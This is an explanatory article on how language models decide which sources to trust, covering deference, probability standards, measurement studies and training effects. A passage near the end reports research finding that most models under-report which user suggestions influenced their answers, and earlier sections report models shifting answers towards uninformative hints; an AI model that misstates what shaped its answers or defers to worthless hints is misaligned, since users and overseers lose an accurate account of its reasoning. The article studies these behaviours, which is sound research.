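# How language models decide which sources count as authoritative

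## What it means for a language model to treat a source as authoritative

Large language models are the programs behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People ask them about drug doses, dates, laws and elections, and most of the facts in the answers come from ministries, newspapers, scientific journals, strangers on forums and other sources. These sources often disagree, so an answer has to follow some more than others.

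Suppose someone asks a language model whether large doses of a certain vitamin prevent colds, and the model searches the web. Among the results are a page where a national health agency writes that trials found no benefit, and a transcript of a popular podcast whose host has taken the vitamin for years and says it works. The model might repeat the agency's view and leave out the podcast, describe the question as open, or agree with the host, perhaps because six other websites in the results make the same claim.

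A model treats a source as authoritative when its answer moves towards a claim because of who makes it, by more than the content supports. This movement is called deference. Some deference is sensible, since a health agency has probably read more trials than a podcast host. It is harder to decide how much a model should defer, and to which sources.

### From training to answer

Information reaches a model by two routes, the first of which is training. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, which *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) describes as mostly filtered web pages and books. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, largely by rewarding answers that human raters, or other models applying written rules, score highly. A model's stored knowledge is whatever it can say from training alone.

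The second route is retrieval, in which software fetches documents, often from the web, and places them in the prompt, the text a model processes before it answers. Developers use retrieval partly because models that rely only on stored knowledge tend to make things up (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026, *Whose Facts Win?*). But a retrieved page may contradict the model's stored knowledge or another retrieved page.

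The agency and the podcast can gain or lose weight at five stages: training, search, reading, writing and citing. If thousands of pages in the pretraining text quote the agency and few quote the podcast, the agency's position will probably become the model's default. At the search stage, the model can't use a page that the search misses, however good the page is. CyberScoop's commentary *The quiet way AI normalizes foreign influence* argues that models cite what is available rather than what is credible, because many leading American news outlets sit behind paywalls or block AI tools.

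The source label, meaning the name, web address or job title attached to a text, starts to matter when the model reads the text. Schuster and colleagues gave 13 models pairs of tables about invented people and places. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, and each had an invented source. Most of the models favoured government agencies over newspapers and newspapers over individuals, though repeating the weaker source's claim could reverse the order. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed origin changes how much weight models give evidence, even when nothing in the conversation verifies that origin.

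In the last steps, the model writes the answer and cites sources. It can state the agency's finding as plain fact, attribute it ("according to the agency"), or present it and the podcast host's opinion as two views, and each leaves the reader with a different impression. The model also chooses which pages to link, and these may not be the pages that shaped the answer. Even a model that ranks the agency above the podcast when it has both pages may repeat the podcast's claim if the search returned only the podcast.

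### Evidence from a source, and deference that overrides content

Who is speaking can be good evidence of whether a claim is true. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) imagines a stranger in the street who asserts a sophisticated mathematical proposition that you understand but can't check. Whether you should accept it depends partly on whether the stranger is a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old. In his other example, you sit with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing cars. You have reason to believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is blindfolded.

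The content of a message is also evidence of whether to believe it. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) borrows the idea of "epistemic vigilance" from psychology and distinguishes checking whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning from checking whether the message fits what the listener already knows. A model wrongly defers when it lets its judgment of the speaker replace its judgment of the message, or when a label changes its answer more than the information in the label justifies.

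The first fault is easiest to see in a label-swap test, which keeps a text fixed and changes only its label. According to the University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, models judged identical texts differently depending on the stated author, with a strong bias against Chinese authorship. The models had the whole text to judge, so the label should have made little difference. Kim and colleagues gave two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, evidence that contained the right answer and attributed it to either a reputable source or an anonymous one. The reputable label raised the models' stated confidence but did not reliably raise their accuracy.

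The clearest evidence for the second fault comes from *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked three small models multiple-choice exam questions, hundreds of times each, and added a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)." In other runs the hint came from "my friend" or "my dog". The professor's hints changed the answers most, but the friend's and the dog's also changed them, by nearly the same amount as each other. For two of the models, the researchers also tested prompts that stated how often the source was right. A source that is right 25% of the time on four-option questions does no better than guessing, so its hint should not affect the answer. Both models still shifted substantially towards the hinted answer, even when the prompt said the source was right 0% of the time.

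Guo and colleagues suggest that reward training could produce this. They trained a small artificial model, rewarding it equally for following an informative and an uninformative source, and it ended up with a substantial tendency to follow both. They could not check whether the same thing had happened in the real models. Those models have only two or three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), so the result provides little evidence about the largest systems.

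Models can also pay too little attention to a source. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them that a named news site gave a different figure, and measured how far each model revised its answer. A model that weighed sources well would revise more for reliable sites. The size of the revision had a correlation of 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity, both close to zero, which would mean no relation. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, so the study does not cover the newest systems. Bigger and newer models in the set were better at telling helpful claims from harmful ones, but no better at telling good sources from bad. In a survey by the same team, most of the 299 American users agreed that a model should revise its answer more for a more reliable source.

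### How much a report should count

To call any of this too much or too little, one needs a standard, and probability theory supplies one. Write the chance that a claim is true as odds, so that 50% becomes 1 to 1. A report then multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × P(report if the claim is true) / P(report if the claim is false)

Consider a claim that starts at even odds and is then reported by a source that is right 90% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. The source makes this report with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 9. The odds rise to 9 to 1, a 90% chance that the claim is true. The same report from a second source, equally accurate and independent of the first, multiplies the odds by 9 again, to 81 to 1, or nearly 99%. If the second source copied the first, it would repeat the report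 whether or not the claim was true, so its ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1.

A claim's starting odds matter as much as the source's reliability. If the odds that a claim is true start at 1 to 99, a report from a source that is right 90% of the time raises them only to 1 to 11, or about 8%. A listener who believes whatever that source reports, however unlikely the claim, has let the source override the content.

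*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula in logarithms, where ratios add instead of multiplying, and treats the result as an upper limit. A report of reliability q counts for at most log(q/(1−q)), because an honest reporter who saw only weak evidence can pass on only weak evidence. A source that is right 90% of the time provides stronger evidence when there are more possible wrong answers. If it spreads its errors evenly on a four-option question, it names any particular wrong answer only one time in thirty, so its ratio is 27.

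Copies cause the most trouble in practice. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) retells Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. Two different papers that rely on the same wire report (a story that a news agency sells to many outlets) are somewhat better evidence, but still weaker evidence than two reporters who each went and looked.

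The strength of the evidence from several agreeing reports depends on how far they share their errors. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated exact values for a simple case in which one source issues three agreeing reports, each of which is right 65% of the time. If the errors are independent, the reports count as three independent reports. If the reports' correctness correlates at 0.3, they count as 1.70, and at 0.6 they count as 1.27. At a correlation of 1, the reports are in effect copies and count as one. Starting from even odds, three independent reports raise the probability that the claim is true to 86%, while three copies raise it to only 65%.

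When the prompt spelled out how the reports depended on one another, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted them almost exactly right. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three copies of one report as nearly three separate reports, and GPT-6 Luna adjusted too little in most cases.

Search results don't show which sites copied from which. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found a near-copy in another outlet for 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles, which they consider a lower bound. They also tested models on invented claims about invented people. Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, accepted 6% of the false claims when given one report and 71% when given three identical reprints under different outlets' names. Adding a note that all the reprints were one wire story made no significant difference to Llama's acceptance rate, but it reduced Gemini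 2.5 Pro's from 76% to zero. In the vitamin case, the six websites that agree with the podcast may be six independent reports or may only repeat the host's claim, and a capable model's main problem is finding out which.

### Lean, slant and unreliability

Unlike the imaginary source so far, many real sources err more often in one direction than the other. An advocacy group might assert its side's claim 95% of the time when the claim is true and 40% of the time when it is false, and otherwise deny it. Its assertion is then about 2.4 times as likely if the claim is true (0.95/0.40), which raises a 50% chance that the claim is true to only about 70%. The group denies a true claim 5% of the time and a false one 60% of the time, so a denial is 12 times as likely if the claim is false and lowers the same 50% chance to about 8%.

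Over an even mix of true and false claims, this group is right 77.5% of the time. An even-handed source with the same accuracy would have a ratio of about 3.4 whichever way it reported. A single reliability score, like the one Ashkinaze and colleagues used for news sites, would be the same for both, but a reader should treat them quite differently. When a business lobby concedes that a tax cut lost revenue, or a trade union concedes that a higher minimum wage reduced employment, the concession deserves more weight than the same sentence from a neutral source of equal accuracy.

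A source's *lean* is its political position, its *slant* is a tendency to err or to select what it reports in one political direction, and its *unreliability* is a tendency to be wrong often, in any direction. A newspaper with a firmly left-wing or right-wing opinion page can lean without being slanted if its factual errors favor both sides equally. A careless gossip site may be unreliable without having any politics. An outlet can be slanted even if every sentence it publishes is true, for example if it covers only the crimes of immigrants or only the misconduct of the police.

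Unreliability moves a source's likelihood ratios towards 1, so its reports count for less whichever side they support. If a source is slanted, its reports count for less when they favour its own side and for more when they go against it. Lean alone requires no correction, though it is a fair reason to check for slant. Knowing how members of a profession vote, academics included, establishes their lean, but showing that their findings err in one direction takes other evidence.

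Psychologists make a similar distinction between doubt about a speaker's competence and doubt about the speaker's motives, which are one common cause of slant (*Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication*, 2025). In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models from 2025 or earlier discount a speaker with something to gain. They compared the language models with a mathematical model of a listener who works out what a speaker would recommend, given the speaker's own payoff and how much the speaker cares about the listener. In short scenarios that stated the payoff and the relationship, correlations with this listener were above 0.78 for models without a separate reasoning step and 0.32 to 0.72 for reasoning models. On 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, the correlation fell below 0.2, although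 a prompt that drew attention to intentions and incentives improved it considerably. If a vitamin company sponsors the podcast host's show, the host is much closer to the YouTube case than to the short scenarios.

### Goldman's novice, and what a model can use

All these calculations assume that somebody knows the 90% or the 40%, but usually nobody does. Goldman's paper is about a listener in that position, whom he calls the novice. The novice hears two apparent experts contradict each other and has no opinions in the field that he is willing to rely on. Goldman thinks the novice can sometimes have good reason to believe one rather than the other, and lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments the two experts give, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals of the two (credentials included), the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

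On many questions, a language model's stored knowledge is better than a layperson's. Its position is then more like that of a scientist, who can judge a colleague by checking the colleague's claims against her own views, than that of a novice. But the model's knowledge also came from sources. If the pretraining text included many articles repeating a health agency's claims, the model's stored knowledge is only a partly independent check on the agency's page.

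Arguments are the evidence a model can use best, provided the search returns the whole argument and not a two-line extract. Goldman's novice often can't assess the technical premises, so he has to rely on indirect signs, such as one expert rebutting every point while the other leaves objections unanswered. Goldman warns that quickness and polish mislead, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have both. A current model can follow much of the technical argument directly, so it needs indirect signs less.

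Goldman's best-known argument is that agreement among experts can be worthless as evidence. Suppose expert X has asserted a claim and Y then agrees. Y's agreement supports the claim only if Y is more likely to agree with X when the claim is true than when it is false. If Y follows X blindly, both probabilities are 1, so Y's agreement adds nothing. The same holds if both probabilities are 80%. To add evidence, Y must have some independent chance of catching X's mistakes, for instance by running a separate experiment or testing X's reasons against objections.

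The philosopher David Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that this principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. If a follower chose her guru carefully from among many, her choice is some evidence that the guru is good. Likewise, the number of newspapers that subscribe to a news agency is some evidence of the agency's quality, but it adds very little evidence about whether a particular story is true. A model can count the pages that agree, and dates, bylines and agency credits sometimes reveal copying, but often nothing on the page does.

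Credentials are easy for a model to read. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, since the people who award a degree certify that the candidate has mastered what they themselves accept. Credentials therefore have the same problem of independence as other forms of agreement. Models can also rate news outlets with some accuracy. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had models score each news site before answering, the scores correlated at 0.41 with established reliability ratings. The models applied these scores only in part, with a correlation of 0.46 between score and revision.

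A page's funding disclosure is evidence of its source's interests. Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the analyses with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may choose more promising drugs to analyse, so bias may not explain the whole gap. Goldman says that bias across a whole field is harder to detect, because the other experts one would ask for confirmation share it. The problem is worse for a model if the same field also wrote much of what it learned in training.

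A source's track record may be a novice's best evidence of its expertise. A layperson in the year 2000 cannot predict whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens, and an astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models followed a source more often as its stated past accuracy rose. The dog experiments show that small models, at least, can respond to a track record by the wrong amount. Search results rarely come with a record attached, and a record on one subject may not carry over to another. Ashkinaze and colleagues give the example of Drugs.com, which is more credible about drugs than about films.

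Goldman gets around the shortage by starting with the few experts whose records people can check. Others whom those experts trained or vouch for earn some trust as well. On this view, the health agency's standing in the vitamin case depends on how often its past advice and that of the scientists it relies on turned out to be right.

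## How deference to a source is measured

A model that agrees with the health agency in the vitamin case may be relying on the agency's name, the trials the agency describes, or information from its training. A single answer doesn't show which, so researchers compare a model's answers to prompts that are as alike as possible except for the source.

Most of the tests measure a source preference, a tendency to pick or believe one source over another when the content is equal. Whether a preference amounts to too much deference also depends on how reliable the sources are.

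### Asking the model

The easiest method is to ask models which sources are credible. Yang and Menczer had models give each source a credibility score in isolation. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) set out to extend that work in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* Schuster and colleagues had models compare sources in pairs. In a typical prompt, they asked "Who would you rate higher in terms of credibility?" and offered an invented newspaper and an invented person. For each type of contrast, they ran 1,000 pairs in both orders, drew the question from 20 wordings, and recorded how far the probability of each answer was from 50%.

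The result is a stated preference, which researchers can easily check against expert ratings, as Ashkinaze and colleagues did for news sites. But the prompt gives the model only names to judge, so the method can't show whether the model would follow the same ranking when two documents contradict each other.

### Label-swap tests

In their main experiment, Schuster and colleagues give the model the documents, which are paired tables about invented people and places. They made each of the 7,440 pairs by changing one detail of an original table, such as a date of birth. The model answers a multiple-choice question about that detail, with the two conflicting values as options A and B.

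Each pair runs first without any sources, and the researchers read off the probabilities of the letters A and B. They then attach a source to each table, for example an invented civil registry to A and an invented social media user to B, and run it again. The score is the difference:

source preference = P(A with labels) − P(A without labels)

If the labels move A from 0.50 to 0.62, the score is +0.12. The researchers averaged the score over all pairs, showing each pair in both orders. A positive score means A's label adds more support to A than B's label adds to B, so the score depends on both labels. To test one label alone, they marked the other table "No source available".

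Whether +0.12 is a large shift depends on how reliable the two sources are. Moving from 0.50 to 0.62 multiplies even odds by about 1.63. When two sources with independent errors contradict each other and one must be right, the correct multiplier is the first source's odds of being right divided by the second's. A source that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4, and one that is right 71% of the time has odds of about 2.45, so the full shift would be justified for this pair. If the two sources were equally reliable, any shift would be a mistake. Nobody can say how reliable an invented registry is, so the test can show that labels matter and in which direction, but it can't show that the model defers too much.

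Several checks support the design. The models sorted the invented names into the right type at least 98% of the time. Without labels, they chose the altered detail about as often as the original (49% to 54%). When the researchers gave newspapers circulation figures, the models favoured those with higher figures. To test whether the models simply preferred larger numbers, the researchers presented the same kind of figures as article ID numbers, and the preference disappeared.

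Invented sources can't reveal how a model treats Reuters or Fox News. For that, Khan and colleagues used real names on made-up articles. They generated 25 pairs of short news stories, each pair covering one topic in different words, and tagged them with the names of 60 American and British outlets. Twelve models then chose the story with the higher journalistic standards. Every outlet met every other equally often, so a simple percentage was enough:

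preference percentage = comparisons the outlet won / all comparisons it took part in

An outlet that wins 8 of 10 comparisons against one rival and 6 of 10 against another scores 14/20, or 70%. The score depends on which other outlets are in the pool, so adding a dozen obscure websites would probably raise every well-known outlet's percentage.

Real articles from different outlets also differ in wording, emphasis and quality. Khan and colleagues dealt with this in a second experiment on 3,855 news events from AllSides.com, a site that sets articles from the left, centre and right side by side. For each event, the model picked one of three articles, with the outlets' names hidden in one run and shown in another. In further runs, the researchers swapped the names between articles, for instance giving the left-leaning outlet's name to the right-leaning outlet's article. Comparing the hidden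 and shown runs gives the effect of the names in their usual places. Swapping the names shows whether the model's choices follow the name or the text, and here the names had a large effect. However, a swapped article may not read like the outlet it is attributed to, and a model could react to that mismatch.

### Endorsement tests

Other researchers name the source in a hint instead of in a document. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 models on multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine. Each question appeared in nine prompts: one with no hint, four in which people of increasing rank endorsed the right answer, and four in which the same people endorsed a wrong one. In medicine, the ranks ran from a first-year student to a board-certified physician. Each hint stated that the person thought the answer was X, without giving an argument.

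They compared each hinted run with the plain run in three ways:

- change in accuracy = accuracy with the hint − accuracy without it
- change in entropy = H with the hint − H without it, where H = −Σ p log p over the answer options
- robustness rate = share of questions on which the model's answer stays the same

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability across the answer options. With natural logarithms, four options at 0.25 each give an entropy of 1.39, one option at 0.70 and three at 0.10 give 0.94, and one at 0.97 and three at 0.01 give 0.17. A hint that moves the model from 0.94 to 0.17 changes its entropy by −0.77, which means the model is more confident, whether or not the favoured answer is right. If accuracy and entropy fall together, the hint has produced confident errors, as Mammen and colleagues found with some high-ranking endorsers. The robustness rate also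 needs careful interpretation, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time counts as perfectly robust.

The design lacks a hint with no person attached, so it can't separate the effect of naming a person from the effect of adding a hint. Qwen-2.5-14B answered 29.5% of the algebra questions correctly without a hint, and its accuracy rose by 11 to 19 points with a *wrong* hint, depending on who gave it. The wrong answer itself is unlikely to have helped, so the extra line probably changed something else, perhaps how the model handled the answer format. This problem doesn't affect comparisons between ranks, because those hints differ only in the person named. Guo and colleagues' hints from "my dog" are close to the missing control.

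Mammen and colleagues also read the probabilities of the answer letters directly, before the models wrote anything. This makes the results exactly repeatable, but it prevented the reasoning models in the set from reasoning before they answered.

### Matched comparisons in live search

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies live search, where researchers can't hold the content fixed because each website offers its own items. Twelve models worked through 4,822 requests for products, hotels and research papers. For each request, the model wrote a query, received up to ten results with titles, short extracts and web addresses, and selected those worth showing to the user. A separate model, which did not see the site names, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. To compare similar items, the researchers then paired results from the same list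 that came from different sites and met the same requirements.

To cancel out the effect of position, the experiment used every rotation of each list. A list of nine results ran nine times, so each result appeared once in each place. To compare two results, A and B, the experiment matched the run that had A in a given place with the run that had B there, and did this for every place. Each comparison scored +1 if the model selected only A, −1 if it selected only B, and 0 if it selected both or neither.

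A plain average of these scores would flatter a site that mostly met unpopular competitors. The researchers therefore used a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that works out ratings from paired contests, much as chess ratings do. It gives each site a rating β, estimated from all the comparisons at once. An extension by Davidson allows for ties. For two sites with ratings β₁ and β₂, the chances of the three outcomes are proportional to these weights:

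- only the first site's result selected: exp(β₁)
- only the second site's result selected: exp(β₂)
- a tie: ν × exp((β₁ + β₂)/2)

The tie parameter ν controls how common ties are. An average site has a rating of 0, and a site's preference score τ is its expected lead over that average site:

τ = (exp(β) − 1) / (exp(β) + 1 + ν × exp(β/2))

With a rating of 0.3 and a tie parameter of 1, the weights are 1.35 for the site, 1 for the average site and 1.16 for a tie, which add up to 3.51. The model selects only the site's result 38.4% of the time and only the average site's 28.5%, and the remaining 33.1% are ties. The site's lead is 0.35/3.51, or about 10 percentage points. With a tie parameter of 5, the same rating gives a lead of only about 4 points, so ratings from models with different tie rates aren't directly comparable, and the scores in points are more useful.

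A single rating per site is a simplification. Across pairs of sites, the results implied by the fitted model correlated with the observed results at between 0.54 and 0.76. The matching is also imperfect. The judging model agreed with human annotators on 85% to 89% of requirements, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. Even when two hotels both offer breakfast and a sea view, they can differ in other ways that matter to a guest.

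A preference between matched items doesn't prove that the site's name caused it. Song and colleagues tested the name separately. They hid names and addresses in the same lists, and they also swapped addresses between matched items. Both changes affected what the models selected. The researchers did not test news sites.

### Counting citations

Anyone can run a citation count on a finished product, because the method doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. The researcher sends an assistant a fixed set of questions, collects the links in its answers and counts them by website. The count reflects the whole process, from search to finished answer.

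A count of links doesn't show whether the search or the model is responsible for an outlet's share. Suppose an outlet receives 10% of the links. The model cited it at twice its share of the search results if it supplied 5% of the retrieved pages, but at half its share if it supplied 20%. Distinguishing these cases requires the list of retrieved pages. If paywalls exclude leading news outlets from the search, as CyberScoop argues, those outlets will have low counts even if the model ranks them first.

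Even with the list, an outlet may get its links because its pages answer the questions better or appear higher up. Song and colleagues designed their matching to remove these advantages. A link also doesn't prove that the page influenced the answer. Citation counts are best for showing where assistants send readers.

### What can distort the results

A model can appear to prefer a source simply because of where it is listed. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, asked models to choose among four meaningless labels in changing orders. Grok 3 picked the first label in all 50 of its answers, while a version of Cohere's Command model picked the label "RV" in 47 of 48 usable answers, wherever it appeared. Across 711 such tests, models favored the first option in 266 and avoided it in 211. If a study always listed the newspaper first, researchers could easily mistake a habit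 of picking the first option for trust in newspapers.

Showing each pair of tables in both orders removes the error from position bias but can shrink the measured source preference. Suppose a model gives a 0.90 probability to whichever table comes first, and a pair of source labels multiplies the odds of choosing table A by 1.63, enough to move an unbiased model from 0.50 to 0.62. The probability of choosing A rises from 0.90 to 0.94 when A comes first, and from 0.10 to 0.15 when it comes second. The average gain is about 0.045, compared with 0.12 for the unbiased model. Schuster and colleagues found smaller source preferences in models with stronger position bias (a correlation of −0.4), and they regard their estimates as conservative.

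Answers can also change when the prompt stays the same. Satla and Nagaraj gave GPT-4o 50 reasoning questions, and repeating the original prompt word for word changed four answers. Changing only the option identifiers changed 11. Accuracy was 39 out of 50 with both the original and the new identifiers, because five answers became right and five became wrong. A test of source labels therefore needs exact repeats for comparison and should track individual answers as well as overall accuracy.

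A model's existing knowledge limits how much any label can sway it. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) attached users' suggestions to trivia questions and to questions about popular misconceptions. Wrong suggestions swayed leading models 0.6% to 5.9% of the time on trivia and 3.1% to 11.8% on misconceptions, depending on the model. A test with easy questions will therefore find less deference than one with hard questions, even in the same model. Using invented facts avoids this problem, but then the model can't check a claim against anything, as it often can in real use.

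Forced choice is also artificial, because a prompt that accepts only A or B prevents an assistant from telling the user that two sources disagree. Schuster and colleagues repeated their test with a third option, "Can't be answered". Most models rarely chose it, although nothing in the tables could settle the question. Qwen2.5-32B was an exception, giving it an average probability of 59% without labels and 46% with them. The order of the source types stayed the same for 11 of the 13 models, so forced choice did not create the ranking. Results could still differ when models write free-form answers.

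Studies of politics also need a list of which outlets lean left or right, and people dispute such lists. Khan and colleagues took theirs from an existing dataset, which has separate entries for the news and opinion pages of both Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal*. They assigned no lean to the European and Chinese outlets in another part of their study because they knew of no reliable measure.

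The list used to classify outlets by political leaning can change a study's main result. Suppose a model's preference percentages are 50, 55 and 60 for three left-leaning outlets and 50, 55 and 75 for three centrist ones. The centrist outlets average 60 and the left-leaning ones 55. If another list classifies the outlet with 75 as left-leaning, the left-leaning average rises to 60 and the centrist average falls to 52.5, although the model's preferences are unchanged. Studies that publish a score for each outlet let readers recalculate the averages with a list they accept.

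### Stated and revealed preferences

Most of these methods are needed because models' stated preferences do not always match their choices. Schuster and colleagues compared the two for 15 contrasts, such as government against newspaper, in each of 13 models, giving 195 cases. In 139, the direct question produced a significantly stronger preference in the same direction as the model's choices between tables. In 38, a significant preference reversed. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, for example, favoured younger people over older ones when the tables conflicted, but named the older person as more credible when asked. The other 18 cases fitted neither description.

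In many of the reversals, a model whose choices differed from those of the other models agreed with them when asked directly. Agreement between the models' rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.59 for choices to 0.77 for direct questions. Someone who relied on direct questions would usually get the direction of the preferences right, but would overestimate their strength and how alike the models are.

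Khan and colleagues found that the match between models' stated preferences and their choices varied widely between models and between sets of sources. When asked directly, GPT-4.1 Mini ranked news accounts with fewer followers above those with more, but it gave more weight to large followings when it chose between articles. Similarly, Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models only partly applied their own reliability scores. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the gap in current systems is uncertain.

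### Ratings, corrections and self-reports

A label can also change how a model rates an answer without changing whether the model corrects it. Satla and Nagaraj gave models a proposed answer and attributed it to the model itself, to another assistant, or to no one. Some prompts asked for a reliability rating from 1 to 7, and others asked the model to keep or correct the answer. Averaged over 40 model versions, the same text scored 0.105 points higher when it was attributed to the model itself than when it was attributed to another assistant (95% interval 0.058 to 0.157). In the correction task, all 34 versions they could compare corrected every wrong answer under both labels.

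The correction task may have been too easy, since no effect of the label can show up when every score is 100%. Still, ratings alone don't show that the label would change a decision.

Measuring deference would be simpler if a model could report which information had influenced its answer. Zhou and colleagues tested this by asking models to end each answer with a line naming any supplied information the answer depended on, or "none". They checked that line with a removal test, which runs the same question four more times without the information. They counted the information as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it and at most once without it. They counted it as not influential if the model rejected the suggested answer when given the information, or gave that answer at least three times without it. They excluded cases where exactly two of the four runs produced the suggested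 answer.

They scored the reports by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential cases the model reports + share of non-influential cases it leaves out)

A model that always or never names the information scores 0.50. GPT-5.5 named the user's suggestion in 55% of the cases where it was influential and correctly left it out in 77% of the others, which gives ½ × (0.55 + 0.77) = 0.66. This was the highest score among eleven leading models, and the lowest was 0.50. Most of the models under-reported influential suggestions. Claude Opus 5.5 named them 10% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 17%. GPT-5 mini named suggestions 71% of the time when they were influential and 65% when they weren't. The sources a model names are therefore a poor guide to what influenced its answer, at least when the source is the user.

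Training can improve these reports. Zhou and colleagues' method, CREDIT, takes a model's own answers, replaces the final line with the result of the removal test, and trains the model on the edited answers. It raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 0.49 to 0.86. Training the same model to report the influence in its reasoning worked less well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.74 in the reasoning and only 0.50 in the final answer, which is the part users see.

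The improvement carried over only partly to other kinds of information. A version trained on user suggestions alone became worse at reporting the influence of search-tool results, and its score fell from 0.72 to 0.53. With the full training, Qwen3-8B reached 0.75 when the prompt contained two conflicting pieces of information, as in a search that returns both the agency and the podcast. The removal test, which reruns the model without each piece of information, misses information that only strengthens an answer the model would have given anyway. Zhou and colleagues still treat it as the reference standard, though it requires more computation as the number of sources in the prompt grows.

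## What training teaches a model about sources

Models can favour some kinds of source before anyone trains them to act as assistants. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2, a small open model from Meta, conflicting facts about invented people. The model learned the facts more readily from text written like a newspaper than from text written like a novel. Nobody had instructed it to prefer that style, so the preference probably came from pretraining.

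### How predicting text could teach reliability

Pretraining rewards a model for giving a high probability to the next word, whether or not the text is true. Learning what a reliable source says can still improve the model's predictions. If an encyclopaedia article gives a chemist's birthplace as Warsaw, obituaries, textbooks and quiz sites probably do too, so a model that has learned the article's contents will predict them better. A forum joke that gives the birthplace as Las Vegas does little to help the model predict other text.

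For training to produce trust in a source, a model has to learn which sources agreed with other text in the past, and then absorb *new* claims from those sources more readily.

*Taken out of context* (Berglund et al., 2023) tested the first of these by fine-tuning GPT-3, which means training the finished model further on a small set of texts. The texts described 60 invented chatbots, with two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, giving different descriptions of each. For 40 of the chatbots, the texts also included unattributed descriptions, each matching one outlet's version. When these always matched TechNews, the model gave TechNews's version 98% of the time when asked about the other 20 chatbots. When they matched TechNews only 75% of the time, it still did so 92% of the time.

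A model that must give a single answer does best by always following the better source, so 92% is not a mistake in itself. But a user who sees only the answer can't tell that the source behind it is wrong one time in four.

### The two-stage experiment

The second step is harder to show. The main evidence is a 2023 experiment by Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, described in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024). They took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced the names with random strings, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. They then fine-tuned Pythia, an open research model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages.

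The first stage of training mixed definitions with question-and-answer pairs. Each definition linked a random string to a person ("xyz" is Cleopatra), and the question-and-answer pairs gave facts about the string (what did "xyz" do? Queen). Every definition began with one of two tags, each also a random string. Definitions with the first tag always matched the answers, while those with the second never did. For example, a definition with the second tag might identify "abc" as Socrates while the answers placed "abc" in the United Kingdom. Because the tags had no prior meaning, only this training could teach the model to treat them differently.

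In the second stage, the model saw only definitions of new strings that stood for new people. Both tags appeared, but there were no questions, so treating the tags differently did not help the model in training. When the researchers later asked about the new people, the model answered better if the definition had carried the reliable tag, even though it had predicted both kinds of definition equally well during training. The earlier training had changed how the model learned in the second stage, although nobody had designed it to. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning.

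The difference was small but held up over 20 repetitions. It became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with size. The researchers also found it in other model families and in an image-recognition network, with a weak version in a tiny language model trained from scratch. But it depended on details that should not matter. On the most direct test, which asked for the person's name, the effect appeared only when the name came last in the definition.

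In one variant, a few definitions tagged as reliable contradicted the answers in the training text, and a few tagged as unreliable matched them. When the tags were 95% accurate, the model, trained by ordinary next-word prediction, absorbed the wrong definitions from the reliable source *more* than the right ones from the unreliable source, even though the answers showed which definitions were right.

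The second stage also included a third tag that the model had never seen. On the naming test, the model learned more from this unknown source than from the reliable one. The first stage may have mainly taught it to discount the unreliable tag, but the researchers say they are unsure.

### Two possible mechanisms

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest two explanations, which could both be right. The first concerns gradients. A gradient is the direction in which one training example pushes the model's parameters. If a definition and the matching answers push in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answers, including answers the model has never seen. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity:

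alignment = (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| |g₂|)

Here g₁ is the gradient from the definition and g₂ is the gradient from a question-and-answer pair. The result is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Alignment was higher for definitions with the reliable tag, even for people who had not yet appeared in training.

The cause of the alignment is less clear. Training in small random batches is known to favour it, and the effect faded as the batches grew and nearly disappeared when each step used the whole dataset. But the model also did worse at everything in those runs, so they don't establish the cause.

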